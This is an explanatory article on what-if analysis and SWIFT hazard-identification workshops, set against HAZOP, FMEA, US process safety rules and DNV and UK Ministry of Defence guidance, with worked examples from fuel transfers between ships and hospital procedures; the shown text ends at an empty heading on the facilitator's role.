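# What-if analysis and the structured what-if technique (SWIFT) as methods of finding hazards

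## What are what-if analysis and SWIFT?

What-if analysis is a way of finding out how a system could cause harm before it does so. People who know the system, which might be a chemical plant, a ship or a hospital procedure, meet and ask questions such as "what if the pump fails?" For each question, they work out what would happen, check which protections already exist, and recommend a change where the protection seems inadequate. The structured what-if technique, or SWIFT, is a version of this method in which a facilitator (the person who leads the workshop) takes the group through a prepared list of kinds of failure. Both methods come from the chemical industry. The American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP) reports that companies in energy, manufacturing, food processing and healthcare now use the what-if method as well.

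### Hazards, safeguards and coverage

A hazard is a source of possible harm, or a condition that could lead to it. A safeguard is anything already in place that prevents a hazardous event or limits its consequences. Suppose a school takes 30 seven-year-olds to a swimming pool. The deep end and the wet floor are hazards. The lifeguard, the rope across the pool and the regular head count are safeguards. A teacher who asks "what if the lifeguard has to leave the poolside to treat a cut knee?" has begun a what-if analysis. The consequence is that no lifeguard is watching the water, the remaining safeguards are the rope and the other teachers, and the recommendation might be a second lifeguard.

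Coverage is the share of a system's real hazards that a study finds. If the trip has ten serious hazards and the teachers list seven, their coverage is 70 per cent. The teachers cannot work out this figure because they do not know all ten hazards, which makes coverage hard to measure.

Missing a hazard matters more than making a mistake at a later stage. Turner (2019), a safety consultant, points out in *Risk Assessing the Risk Identification Process* that identification is the first step in risk management, so the people who design controls never learn of a hazard missed there. Turner adds that a plant with several independent barriers may still withstand an event that nobody foresaw. That would be partly luck, since nobody chose the barriers with that event in mind.

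What-if analysis belongs to a family of team-based methods that, according to Turner, share four features. A small team, usually from several disciplines, holds a facilitated discussion. The team discusses hazards, their safeguards and any recommendations. It asks the same questions about each part of the system in turn. Somebody, often a dedicated scribe, records the results line by line in a worksheet. SWIFT has all four features, though it does not appear in Turner's table of popular techniques, which he says is not exhaustive.

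### HAZOP and FMEA

The two best-known relatives are HAZOP and FMEA, and most arguments about SWIFT are comparisons with one or the other.

HAZOP stands for hazard and operability study. The team divides a design into nodes, such as a single length of pipe, and agrees on each node's design intent, meaning what it is supposed to do. The team then applies fixed guidewords to each parameter, such as flow. "No" flow suggests a blocked line, and "reverse" flow suggests backflow. For every deviation that makes sense, the team records causes, consequences, safeguards and actions. According to Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021), the Malaysian edition of the international standard IEC 31010, teams usually do this at the detailed design stage because a full diagram exists by then and changes are still practicable.

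In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team lists every item of equipment or step of a procedure, asks how each can fail, and traces the effects. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Prevention Program (Program 3)*, guidance for operators of hazardous chemical processes, gives these failure modes for a running pump: it does not stop when it should, it stops when it should run, or its seal or casing leaks or ruptures. FMEA considers failures one at a time, so it can miss two faults that are dangerous only in combination. Hospitals use an adapted version, HFMEA, to analyze the steps of care.

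Both methods require a system already divided on paper into parts with known functions, but a team can start a what-if analysis with only a basic understanding of the process and its own experience.

### Four methods with similar names

Plain what-if analysis is brainstorming with a scribe to record it. In the EPA's description, people familiar with a process ask about possible failures or raise concerns such as "I worry about contamination during unloading". The group then sorts the questions into areas, and one or more members answer the questions in each area. For example, someone might ask what would happen if the raw material arrived at the wrong concentration. The team works out that acid at double strength would set off an uncontrollable reaction, and recommends a way to keep out the wrong acid or stop the feed. The method doesn't tell the team what to ask about. *What-If & SWIFT*,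 by the inspection company TÜV AUSTRIA, notes that the outcome therefore depends strongly on the team's experience. The chemical engineers whose handbook the EPA follows call the procedure powerful in experienced hands, but warn that otherwise "the results are likely to be incomplete". The traditional form also has no step for rating risks. Bruce Lyon and Georgi Popov tried to close this gap in 2020 with structured what-if risk assessment, a variant that ASSP has publicised.

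In checklist analysis, by contrast, an experienced person turns codes, standards and past practice into a list of specific items. An analyst then tours the plant and marks each item "yes", "no", "not applicable" or "need more information". The method is cheap and suits equipment that standards already govern, such as storage tanks and propane installations, but the list covers only what its compiler already knew.

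What-if/checklist analysis combines the two, usually with free questioning first and the checklist afterwards to catch omissions. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) defines it broadly, allowing the team to order its questions by a checklist or by any other list of "broad categories of concern". This definition does not distinguish between two kinds of list that have different uses. A prompt list names categories, such as operating errors, to help the team decide where to look next. A checklist names particular items, such as flash points, for the team to consult once it has run out of its own ideas.

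SWIFT is a kind of what-if/checklist analysis, by AIChE's definition, with a set order of work. The team works through the prompt list one category at a time, and a facilitator keeps the team to that order. In the original version, each category also has its own checklist, which the team consults before moving to the next category.

The EPA guidance gives rough durations for the older methods on a large or complex process:

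| Method | Where the questions come from | Evaluating the process | Writing up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist analysis | Codes, standards, past practice | 3–5 days | 2–4 days |
| Plain what-if analysis | The team's experience | 4–7 days | 4–7 days |
| What-if/checklist analysis | The team's experience, then a checklist | 4–7 days | 1–3 weeks |
| FMEA | Each item of equipment and its ways of failing | 1–3 weeks | 2–4 weeks |
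| HAZOP | Guidewords applied to each parameter at each node | 1–3 weeks | 2–6 weeks |
| SWIFT | A prompt list, the team's experience, often a checklist | No estimate | No estimate |

These figures are rules of thumb from a 1992 handbook by AIChE's Center for Chemical Process Safety, not measurements, and some look odd. For a small system, the handbook allows one to three days to evaluate the process by plain what-if analysis but only 6 to 12 hours with a checklist added. The figures suggest that what-if/checklist analysis saves time over a HAZOP mainly at the upper end, where the evaluation takes seven days rather than three weeks, since the two take similar amounts of time at the lower end.

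### Legal standing

US regulations accept what-if analysis as a way to find process hazards. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has a process safety management rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, which protects workers by requiring employers who handle highly hazardous chemicals to carry out a process hazard analysis. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a parallel rule to protect the public and the environment beyond the site, and it copied OSHA's wording wherever it could. Operators must use one or more of these techniques: what-if, checklist, what-if/checklist, HAZOP, FMEA, fault tree analysis (which reasons backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it), or an appropriate equivalent.

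The rule's authors did not name SWIFT. A SWIFT study would most naturally count as what-if/checklist analysis, and failing that as an equivalent method.

Employers who choose a simpler method still have the same other duties. The team must include someone with experience of the process and someone who knows the technique. It must cover previous incidents that could have been catastrophic, the siting of the plant, human factors, and the consequences if controls fail. Employers must update the analysis at least every five years. They may reject a recommendation only if they document that the team got relevant facts wrong, that the measure is unnecessary or infeasible, or that an alternative protects people well enough. OSHA's enforcement directive, *29 CFR 1910.119, Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* (1994), directed inspectors to go beyond the paperwork by comparing an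 employer's procedures with acceptable industry practice, interviewing employees and observing conditions on site.

*Hazard identification using SWIFT*, by the consultancy Wilde Analysis, describes how the defence manufacturer BAE Systems hired the firm to chair a series of SWIFT workshops on a test facility in Barrow-in-Furness. The site came under Britain's 2015 regulations on major accident hazards. According to the consultancy, the authorities required BAE Systems to demonstrate that it had identified and assessed all hazards, and the workshops were meant to provide that demonstration for the facility's safety report. This is hard to demonstrate with SWIFT because the method depends on what a group of people think to ask.

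### Where SWIFT came from

The name began as a trade mark of Det Norske Veritas (DNV), a Norwegian risk consultancy and ship-classification society. DNV's *SWIFT for Hazard Identification* (2004), a module from a training course for the Vietnamese oil company PetroVietnam, claims the mark for the firm's "Structured What-If Checklist Technique" and acknowledges the contribution of GE Plastics. The module, which circulates online in an unofficial copy, gives no date for the invention, so SWIFT dates from 2004 at the latest and may be much older. DNV's instructions have the leader open the discussion with a list of regulatory topics that closely matches the American rule, and they refer to OSHA's provision on managing changes to a plant. The procedure as DNV taught it therefore took its form after that rule did.

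DNV presented SWIFT as an efficient alternative to HAZOP, provided the user could show that circumstances "do not warrant the rigor of a HAZOP". Later accounts often leave out this condition. SWIFT was more efficient because the team examined whole systems or subsystems, while a HAZOP team goes line by line and vessel by vessel, and because it skipped long discussion of areas whose hazards people already understood.

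The UK Ministry of Defence's *SWIFT*, guidance for defence safety staff, also states that the technique began in the chemical process industry as an alternative to HAZOP. Whole paragraphs match DNV's text, so the guidance is good evidence that DNV's version spread but adds little independent evidence about the technique's origin.

### SWIFT in the international standard

SWIFT became more widely known through IEC 31010, the standard on risk assessment techniques that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The first edition, IEC's *Risk management* (2009), described SWIFT as a simpler alternative to HAZOP, originally used for chemical and petrochemical plants but now applied to systems, procedures and organisations generally. That edition cited no publication on the technique. *Beyond FMEA* (Card,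 Ward and Clarkson, 2012) brought SWIFT to the attention of healthcare risk managers. Hospitals had been using FMEA, so Card and his co-authors presented SWIFT as more efficient than FMEA, whereas DNV had promised less labour than HAZOP. Their paper was a commentary in favour of the technique and did not report a trial.

The second edition, IEC's *Risk management* (2019), replaced the first and remains guidance that doesn't require anyone to use a particular technique. Chemical engineers devised SWIFT, but the only reference in the standard's section on it is the healthcare paper, a hospital commentary.

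The 2019 text, which Standards Malaysia adopted unchanged, describes SWIFT as a "high-level risk identification technique". A team can use it on its own or as a first stage, to find the systems that justify the expense of a full HAZOP or FMEA. The text recommends it above all for examining a change, to see which risks the change alters or creates.

The method needs only a clear understanding of the system and its surroundings, and a team drawn from several functions. The facilitator builds up that understanding from interviews, documents and drawings, and normally splits the system into elements before the workshop, though according to the 2009 standard this rarely reaches the detail of a HAZOP. The output is a register of risks, with actions ranked by level of risk, from which managers can draw up a plan. A team that follows the standard therefore rates risks, unlike a traditional what-if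 team.

The standard lists three limitations. A study may miss hazards if the team's experience is too narrow or the prompts are incomplete. Because the study works at a high level, it may not reveal complex, detailed or correlated causes. Its recommendations are often generic, so designing a robust control takes further analysis. The standard gives no figure for how much a typical study misses.

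The 2009 edition lists the need for an "experienced and capable facilitator" first among the limitations. The 2019 edition drops that warning and adds that a facilitator can usually be trained quickly. It gives no reason for the change. A person can learn the procedure quickly and still lack the experience that the earlier edition called for.

The 2019 edition also cautions that all its techniques, including SWIFT, work best when complexity is moderate and some information is available. For very novel or complex problems with little experience behind them, it says conventional analysis "might not be useful or meaningful" and suggests combining several techniques to gain a partial understanding.

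### Two versions under one name

"SWIFT" can refer to either of two procedures. In DNV's version, whose full name includes the word "Checklist" while the standard's does not, the team works through ten question categories, from material problems to environmental release, and finishes each by consulting a checklist written for that category. In the standard's version, and in the healthcare practice that grew up alongside it, the facilitator prepares one shorter prompt list of guidewords such as timing and amount, joins them to openings like "what if" or "how could", and goes back to the same list to see what the discussion has left out.

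The versions also rely on different information about the system. In DNV's version, the leader marks the section under study on an engineering diagram and enters its design intent in the log sheet, the table that holds the team's findings. The Ministry of Defence asks for the same reference documents as a HAZOP. The standard's version is meant for organisations and situations of any kind, many of which have no such diagram. DNV's list of categories can also vary. The ministry prints the original ten categories beside an alternative set of nine, which adds maintenance and leaves out material problems.

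Evidence about one version of SWIFT does not automatically apply to the other. A hospital team with a page of guidewords and a refinery team with ten checklists may both report doing a SWIFT, though the refinery team had far more prompting. Anyone comparing their results needs to know which guidewords or checklists each team used.

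## How is a SWIFT study carried out?

DNV's training module gives detailed instructions for carrying out its version of SWIFT at process plants, and guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence adapts them for ships.

### Preparing for the workshop

A SWIFT study can take place at almost any point in a system's life. *Marine risk assessment* (2002), which DNV wrote for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists SWIFT among the suitable techniques at all five stages of an offshore installation's life, from the feasibility study to abandonment. British defence projects usually use it early. *Preliminary Hazard Identification and Analysis* (2022), a procedure on ASEMS, the Ministry of Defence's website for safety staff, names SWIFT as a typical technique for a project's first hazard study, while the project is still a concept. The team's findings start the hazard log, which later studies update,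 and become evidence in the safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its stated use.

The team has four to eight members, including the leader and a recorder, who fills in the log sheet. At least one must be a technical expert, such as a marine engineer for a ship or a chemist for a plant, and one or two must have operated this kind of system. Others may come from maintenance, instrumentation, quality control or safety. If an expert can't attend, the leader can collect that person's questions beforehand and add them to the checklist.

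A HAZOP leader is supposed to stay out of the discussion, but a SWIFT leader may join in. The ministry explains that the leader may have helped to write the checklist. HSE's report gives stricter advice for group studies, including SWIFT. It says the leader should be independent of the team, for example an outside consultant, and should stop "group think" from suppressing ideas. DNV wrote both that report and the training module, so the firm's advice on the leader's role varies.

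In a small study, the leader can also act as recorder. If the work will take more than half a day, both guides recommend a separate recorder. The ministry warns that a leader who does both jobs is likely to run short of time and leave gaps in the minutes. Even a recorder with no other role is often still typing up one discussion when the team starts the next.

A SWIFT study uses the same reference documents as a HAZOP. DNV lists ten kinds that US regulations require and thirteen optional ones. The required documents include data on each hazardous chemical, the safe upper and lower limits for the process, incident reports, and the piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows the pipes, valves and instruments. The optional ones include operating procedures, alarm settings and outstanding recommendations from earlier audits.

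The team in DNV's own worked example has almost none of this. Their company plans to take deliveries of petrol by road and store it on site. The design has barely begun, and the team has no drawings, only the fuel supplier's sketch of a typical system. DNV calls this a good case for SWIFT. The full list therefore suits a thorough study of a finished design, and a team that only wants to find the major hazards can start with much less. ASEMS likewise advises choosing between SWIFT and HAZOP partly by how much information about the system exists.

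The leader also compiles the checklist from legislation, accident reports, standards and earlier checklists. The ministry contradicts itself about who should see it. In one paragraph it tells the leader to send the checklist to every team member before the first session, but in another it says that the experts should not receive it and that the leader should keep it for prompting. The second instruction fits the rest of the method better. Both guides recommend that the team think for itself first, because people who rely on a checklist as a "cheat sheet" may stop coming up with their own ideas.

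### Scope, sections and design intent

The leader opens the workshop by explaining the method and describing the system. The team then agrees on the system's boundaries and on the kinds of loss that matter. These losses can include poor quality and lost production as well as injury and pollution.

If the system is large, the leader divides it into sections, which are much bigger than HAZOP nodes. A ship's whole propulsion system can be a single section. In a chemical plant, DNV would treat a reactor as one section together with its condenser, pump, heat exchanger, pipework and transfer line to storage. A section can also be an activity, such as everything a crew does between leaving a berth and leaving the harbour. Large sections make it easier to see how components affect one another but also easier to overlook a single component, so both guides advise the leader to err towards too much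 detail.

For each section, the recorder enters the design intent and the normal operating conditions in the log sheet. The ministry's example is a tanker that pumps fuel to another ship at sea. The design intent is to move fuel from the tanker's storage to the receiving ship's storage tank. The tanker holds 50 cubic metres, the receiving tank holds 20, and the fuel flows at 500 litres a minute.

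The team can use these numbers to judge consequences. At 500 litres a minute, the pump would fill an empty 20,000-litre receiving tank in 40 minutes. A tanker that started full would still hold 30,000 litres at that point, so if nobody stopped the pump, it could go on overfilling the tank for another hour.

Before asking any "what if" questions, the leader asks the team about a fixed set of topics: the known hazards, previous incidents, existing controls, what would happen if those controls failed, the layout, and the likely effects on safety and health. The team updates its answers when it finishes the section.

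### The ten categories

The table below lists DNV's ten categories in their original order. The last column gives a paraphrased question from DNV's log sheet for the petrol delivery. In that example, a road tanker carrying 30,000 litres unloads into a 200,000-litre storage tank at a site whose road drains into a river.

| Category | What the team looks for | Example from the petrol delivery |
|---|---|---|
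| Material problems | Dangers of the substances themselves, and the conditions needed to keep them safe | What if a fire starts near the storage tank? |
| External effects or influences | Outside forces, such as freezing weather, arson or a nearby explosion | What if the truck hits the storage tank? |
| Operating errors and other human factors | Every way in which an operator could mistreat the process | What if the truck drives away while still connected? |
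| Analytical or sampling errors | Missed or faulty tests, and injuries to the people who carry them out | What if nobody samples the delivery before unloading it? |
| Equipment or instrumentation malfunction | Mechanical and control failures, and the protective devices that must keep working | What if the storage tank leaks? |
| Process upsets of unspecified origin | Anything that the other categories missed, including disturbances from connected systems | What if the plant suddenly needs more petrol? |
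| Utility failures | Loss of services such as electricity or cooling water | What if the site loses power? |
| Integrity failure or loss of containment | Leaks and ruptures, with the size of each | What if the hose bursts? |
| Emergency operations | Mistakes made during an emergency, and small emergencies that grow | What if an emergency occurs on site during unloading? |
| Environmental release | Escapes to the surroundings, including through vents that work correctly | What if firefighters need a great deal of water to put out a tank fire? |

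The order lets the team build on its earlier answers. If the team has noted under material problems that a liquid needs a chemical inhibitor to stop it from reacting with itself, it can later ask about cold weather under external effects. In DNV's example, freezing weather makes the inhibitor separate from the liquid, which could lead to a runaway reaction and a release.

For operating errors, DNV tells the team to put itself in the operator's place in each mode of operation, including start-up, shutdown and standby. It also reminds the team that many errors come from poor training or badly written instructions, so a question about a careless operator may lead to a recommendation about the manual.

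The team can use the catch-all category of unspecified upsets to record a disturbance without first knowing its cause. The category also prompts the team to consider problems that start in a neighbouring system. In the petrol example, extra demand from the plant could empty the storage tank. The team judged the protection adequate because the tank holds five days' supply at normal demand and the supplier can deliver at a day's notice. If the team suspects that it has missed other hazards, it can carry out what DNV calls a "mini HAZOP" on the section.

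The last three categories draw heavily on the earlier ones. Under loss of containment, the team asks whether errors and failures it has already discussed could combine to cause a leak. DNV expects a thorough team to find few new issues under emergency operations, but it keeps the category separate because people discussing what caused an emergency can easily miss a fault in the emergency procedure itself.

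Outside the process industries, the ministry has the team rank the categories by the hazards of the system and start with the most important. The team then considers the worst hazards while people are fresh, but may lose some of the benefit of DNV's order.

### Working through one category

The leader names the category and either asks for questions or offers the first one. The questions don't have to begin with "what if". The recorder writes down each question, and the team usually waits to answer until it runs out of questions. Both guides explain that if people stop to discuss one question, they may forget the next or never think of it.

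The recorder then reads the questions back one at a time. For each, the team works out how the system would respond, and how neighbouring systems or the whole plant would. It identifies the possible consequences and checks the safeguards. If the team is satisfied with the protection, it moves on. Otherwise it writes a recommendation.

The leader can save time by taking the questions with the worst potential consequences first, since a recommendation for a severe case often deals with several milder ones. The team must still consider every question on the list.

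The team turns to the checklist for that category only after answering its own questions. In an example from DNV, a team has raised and answered nine questions about material problems. The leader then reads out the checklist, which includes items such as flammability and flash points (the temperatures at which liquids give off enough vapour to ignite). The team thinks of two more questions, and records and answers them before moving to external effects. DNV made up these numbers to show the order of work, so they aren't evidence of how much a checklist adds in practice.

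According to HSE's report, SWIFT checklists are more open-ended than the detailed lists that engineers use to check a design against good practice. This is deliberate, because a long, prescriptive list could discourage the team from thinking of new kinds of failure.

### From log sheet to recommendation

The ministry's log sheet for the fuel transfer contains five questions. Four of them, in summary, are:

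| Category | What if... | Consequences | Safeguards | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External factors | the sea is heavy? | The two ships could collide | No transfer in conditions above force 4; the ships stay 50 metres apart | None |
| Operating errors | the operator connects the hose to the wrong tank? | The tank could overflow | Operator training and competence | R1: Make sure the right tank is ready before pumping, and have someone else check independently |
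| Loss of integrity | a hose bursts? | Fuel spills on either ship, with possible fire and pollution | Visual check before use; test every six months; operator can stop the pump and close valves by hand | R2: Fit powered valves on both ships so that the crew can cut off the fuel quickly |
| Emergency operations | either ship has to manoeuvre suddenly? | A hose could burst, with possible fire and pollution | The ships would order the hoses disconnected first | R4: Review the hose connections and, if necessary, change them so that the crew can disconnect quickly |

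The fifth question is what happens if the pump casing fails in cold weather. Cast-iron pumps have cracked in the cold, so recommendation R3 is to check what the pumps are made of and replace any cast-iron ones.

The log sheet does not record why the team found some safeguards inadequate, but the reasons are fairly easy to reconstruct. Inspections and tests make a hose less likely to burst, but if it does, the size of the spill depends on how quickly an operator stops the pump and closes the valves. If this takes five minutes at 500 litres a minute, up to 2,500 litres could escape. Powered valves would shorten the delay. In the emergency row, the only safeguard is an order to disconnect, and a ship that has to turn at once may not have time to carry it out.

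The same question can lead to different recommendations in different places. DNV's petrol team also asks about a burst hose and lists the same safeguards, but at its site the fuel would run across the road, into the drains and then into the river. The team therefore recommends a bund, a low wall that contains spills, around the unloading area. At sea, where there is no ground to wall off, the ministry's team recommends valves.

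The heavy-sea row has no recommendation because the team accepted the existing limits. A later reader can't tell how likely or how severe the team thought a collision would be. Both guides say that the team assesses likelihood, but their log sheets have no column for it. The *Guidance Notes on Risk Assessment Applications for the Marine and Offshore Industries* (2020) from the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), another ship-classification society, call for a risk ranking as an output of a what-if analysis.

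ABS's sample worksheet also splits the consequences into two columns, one for the immediate effect on the system and one for the final result, which makes the steps between failure and harm easier to check. One of its questions concerns a ship's air compressor whose intake filter begins to clog. The immediate effect is reduced air flow, and the final result could be a damaged compressor or equipment that stops working for lack of air. The team recommends either adding the existing pressure gauge to the crew's daily rounds or replacing it with a switch that sets off an alarm in a staffed area.

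The ministry's log sheet is an illustration, not a complete study. It has entries in only four of the nine categories that the ministry suggests for ships. No row covers what happens if the operator connects the right tank but leaves the pump running after the 40 minutes are up. A HAZOP team would reach that question by applying "more" to the level in the tank.

### Writing recommendations and finishing the study

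A recommendation should describe the hazard, the equipment or procedures that currently protect against it, and the objective a solution must meet. Both guides tell the team to leave the details to the designers, who may know a better way to reach that objective. R4 follows this advice by requiring that the crew be able to disconnect quickly and leaving the method to the designers. R2 names a particular device as well as its purpose, but the guidance says that managers need not treat such a suggestion as binding or as the only solution.

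The guides differ on who follows up on the recommendations. DNV limits the team's responsibility to identifying the hazards and explaining them properly to management. The ministry also makes a team member responsible for moving the recommendations forward. This makes it less likely that a recommendation will be forgotten, though that person may have no authority over the budget or the design.

After the last category, the leader asks whether "anything else" has come to mind, so that people can raise concerns that fitted no category or occurred to them too late. The team answers any new questions, updates its comments on the opening topics, and repeats the procedure for each remaining section. It then ranks the issues for management. DNV suggests agreeing on roughly the ten most important.

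According to HSE's report, the team should discuss and write down its conclusions during the session, so that they represent the group's view and not one person's. ASEMS requires the final report to list the hazards and the sequences of events that could lead to accidents. The report must also state which information the team used, which checklist or other approach it followed, and whom it consulted. From these details, a later reader can tell which version of SWIFT the team used and which specialists were missing.

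### Batch operations, procedures and modifications

Batch operations make a product in separate loads, one step after another, instead of in a continuous flow. For these operations, DNV divides the work by processing step as well as by equipment, and the team goes through all ten categories for each major step. A reactor with four major steps would need 40 category reviews instead of ten.

The extra work is worthwhile because operators do more by hand in a batch process, so they have more chances to make mistakes and are more exposed to the equipment. Timing also matters, because an ingredient that builds up without reacting may react all at once later and release more energy than the equipment can withstand. A team that asked only about the reactor in general could miss the step at which this can happen.

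When the team reviews a written procedure, it again works step by step. DNV prefers to do this after the team has studied the process itself and identified any changes to the hardware, since those changes may alter the procedure. The main concerns are:

- wrong or incomplete information;
- wrong or incomplete actions;
- actions at the wrong time or in the wrong order.

In the fuel transfer, for example, a team could divide the procedure into connecting the hose, opening the valves, pumping, closing the valves and disconnecting. It might then ask what happens if the crew disconnects the hose before closing the valves. The team should still use all ten categories, though DNV expects material problems, operating errors and emergency operations to produce the most discussion. DNV also recommends checking that the written procedure explains, for each action, what to do, why, where, how, when and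 who is responsible.

For a proposed modification, the team first discusses the technical reason for the change, its expected effect on safety and health, whether operating procedures must change, and how long the change will last. Only then does it ask any questions. DNV adds the design of the relief system, which releases excess pressure, because a change elsewhere in a plant can leave that system too small. The ministry leaves out the relief system and adds the need for new training.

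The effects of a modification can spread in ways that are easy to overlook. DNV warns that new hardware in a batch process may affect several steps. A new raw material normally affects only the step where operators add it and the steps that follow, but recycled solvent can carry traces back to an earlier step. Even if a change to software or a procedure seems to concern only one step, an error in that step may now have different effects later.

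A separate technique called change analysis can help the team decide where to focus its questions. As ABS describes it, analysts choose a comparable system that people already understand well, list every difference, however subtle, and judge whether each could contribute to a loss. ABS's example compares its requirements for gas-fuelled ship engines with its rules for gas-fuelled boilers. One difference is that the engine requirements allow single-walled gas piping. The analysts rate the risks of fire and explosion in the engine compartment as significantly higher overall, and some risks as unchanged or slightly lower. A SWIFT team could ask "what if" about each difference that raises the risk.

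### When to use HAZOP instead

According to both guides, the leader should consider using smaller sections when a system contains unusually hazardous materials, extreme conditions, very complex equipment or controls, or unusual types of equipment. The ministry also lists severe potential consequences, which it defines as multiple deaths or the loss of the "platform", meaning the ship or other vehicle. For parts of the system that meet any of these criteria, the leader may switch to HAZOP because, according to the ministry, it is more systematic and can reveal failures that are not immediately obvious.

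The leader doesn't have to switch, and neither guide gives a threshold, such as a quantity of fuel or a number of people at risk, so the decision is left to judgement. The fuel transfer would pass most of the tests for staying with SWIFT, because its pump, hoses and tanks are ordinary and its controls are simple. But a fire on either ship could kill several people, and the ministry's example does not discuss whether that possibility calls for a HAZOP.

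ABS bases the choice of technique on the team's experience rather than the system's hazards. Where experience is limited, it advises using more predictive and systematic techniques, such as HAZOP or fault tree analysis. This is sensible because a SWIFT study depends heavily on what its members think to ask.

The advice can be hard to follow with a new kind of system. Unusual equipment is a reason to use HAZOP, but the detailed drawings that HAZOP requires may not exist yet. The team may then have to use SWIFT first and do the HAZOP later. ASEMS recommends combining techniques in any case, because no single approach is likely to be sufficient.

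## What do the prompt list and the facilitator contribute?

Clements, in *The Structured What If/Checklist*, a conference paper from the chemical company DuPont, argues that all the common ways of finding hazards are ways of asking "what if". If so, success depends on asking the right questions, and the methods differ in how much they rely on the participants to think of them. According to ASEMS's *HAZOP*, the British chemical company ICI reviewed its hazard studies in the early 1960s and concluded that their quality depended too heavily on who took part. It asked its method-study specialists to devise something more formal, and they developed HAZOP, in which guidewords produce the questions almost mechanically. SWIFT is less mechanical because the team thinks of the questions, and the prompt list and the facilitator are meant to help it notice what its members would otherwise overlook.

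### What a prompt list does

An example in HSE's report on marine risk shows why a prompt list is needed. It concerns a ballast system, which takes in and pumps out seawater to keep a vessel or offshore installation level and stable. The example starts with fifteen brainstormed hazards, including valve failure, power failure, a wrong ballast plan and inadequate training, then gives eight general categories to prompt for more. None of the fifteen hazards belongs under maintenance, emergency operation or external factors. Presumably people who work with ballast think first of pumps, valves and operators. A leader who reads out "external factors" prompts them to think of other hazards, such as a storm that arrives while the tanks are half full. The example is invented and its list of hazards ends in "etc.", so it doesn't show how many hazards a prompt usually adds.

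The list also gives the study an order and a clear end. The hospital toolkit in *Prospective Hazard Analysis* by Ward, Clarkson and colleagues (2010), a project for Britain's Department of Health, divides the preparations for sending a patient home into three steps: writing a discharge summary, confirming it, and preparing the medicine that the patient will take away. A team that applied nine guidewords to each step would have 27 prompts, so the leader could plan the session around that number and would know when it was over. Without a list, a team stops when people run out of things to say, which may only mean that they are tired. But a team can finish its list and still miss a hazard that no prompt brought to mind.

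### Two lists compared

*Structured What-If Technique as a Risk Assessment Tool*, a short guide to the method, lists nine generic guidewords of the kind healthcare teams use. Seven begin with "wrong" (person, place, thing, idea, time, process and amount). The other two are failure of control or detection, and failure of equipment. In the guide's example of a laboratory that receives samples, "wrong time" might lead someone to ask what happens if a sample arrives during a shift change, or how a sample could be left too long at room temperature.

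The UK Ministry of Defence's marine list also has nine headings, but most come with specific items. Those under external factors include fog, vandalism and bomb threats. Those under maintenance include crane lifts, work in confined spaces and what people tell each other at hand-overs. The table applies both lists to the ministry's example of a fuel transfer between two ships.

| What could go wrong | Prompt in the marine list | Prompt in the generic list |
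|---|---|---|
| The crew leaves the pump running after the tank is full | Operating errors, with no mention of quantity | Wrong amount |
| The tanker delivers the wrong grade of fuel | Nothing specific | Wrong thing |
| A sailor misreads the fuel level | Measurement errors | Failure of detection |
| Fog hides one ship from the other | External factors, which names fog | Wrong environment, if someone thinks of weather |
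| A contractor starts welding near the hose | Maintenance, which names hot work | Nothing specific |
| One ship has to leave suddenly | Emergency operations | Nothing specific |

The marine headings mostly describe where trouble comes from, while the generic guidewords describe how any action can go wrong. A team with only the marine list could easily overlook mistakes of quantity or identity, which would be a serious gap in a hospital, where giving one patient another's medicine is an obvious danger. With only the generic list, a team could spend a day on individual steps and never ask about a power cut, a flood or an emergency already under way. It could put a power cut under "failure of equipment", but only after someone had thought of it, which the list is supposed to help them do.

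The generic words are broad enough to work in almost any setting, but the team has to supply more of the detail. The marine list is more detailed but suits ships much better than clinics. Leaders can use both, for example the marine headings for the whole operation and the generic words for each step of the procedure.

*Structured What-If Technique as a Risk Assessment Tool* lets the facilitator choose any guidewords they think appropriate. For HAZOP, however, HSE warns that changing the guidewords may cause a team to overlook hazards, and it prefers standard modifications to improvised ones. The warning applies at least as strongly to SWIFT, because a SWIFT team has no fixed set of process parameters to rely on if someone leaves out a useful guideword.

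### How leaders build their lists

The Ministry of Defence treats its marine list as a starting point. Leaders are supposed to use an analysis of the task as well as the accident reports, standards and legislation that any SWIFT checklist draws on. The ministry also suggests borrowing the headings an accident database uses to sort its cases. An organisation that already sorts its own incidents by root cause can borrow those categories too.

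Accident records remind a team of accidents that have happened elsewhere, but they are a poor guide to new designs. HSE lists this limitation as a weakness of generic hazard checklists. One strength it lists is that a single analyst can prepare a checklist at low cost with very little information about the installation.

Standards contain the judgement of many experts, though often without their reasons. HSE points out that nobody recorded the accidents and worries behind each marine safety rule, so it is hard to tell how much a given rule matters on a particular installation. A leader who copies a rule into a checklist may therefore know what to check without knowing what could happen if the check fails. It would help to turn each rule back into a question, so that a requirement for two escape routes becomes "what if smoke fills one of them?"

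Task analysis, which breaks a job into its steps, depends less on past experience. The ministry considers operating errors too broad a subject for a ready-made checklist, so the leader has to study the particular job first. The ministry suggests looking at staffing levels, workload, shift patterns and training, and at deliberate rule violations as well as honest mistakes.

In Ward and colleagues' flow diagram of hospital discharge, a doctor drafts the summary and the ward pharmacist confirms it or asks for corrections. A technician then checks whether the patient needs more medicine and takes the summary to the hospital pharmacy. A leader who reads the diagram could add the question "what if the doctor changes the prescription after the pharmacy has dispensed it?" The leader can think of this question without an accident report, but needs a correct picture of the work. If staff skip the pharmacist's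 check on busy evenings, a diagram of the official procedure will not show the problem.

### Who should see the checklist, and when

The team asks questions freely before it consults the checklist because people find it hard to think without a list once they have read it. If the checklist then adds nothing, the team has lost only a few minutes.

This is why the ministry's contradictory instructions on circulating the checklist matter. There is a reasonable case for each.

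The ministry calls a well-prepared checklist critical to completeness, and circulating it before the workshop lets members point out anything the leader has left out, such as contractors. Members can also look up facts that would be harder to find during the workshop, such as whether a ship's fuel pumps are made of cast iron.

Holding the checklist back at first keeps the team's thinking independent. If eight people who have never seen the list raise most of its items, the leader has some reason to trust both the team and the list. That agreement would mean very little if they had all read the list the night before. Holding it back is also the only way to find out whether the list adds anything to the team's own ideas.

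A leader can get most of both benefits by having someone outside the workshop review the checklist, and by sending the team only the system documents and the category headings. Members could then send in their own questions, as experts who can't attend already do.

### What the facilitator does

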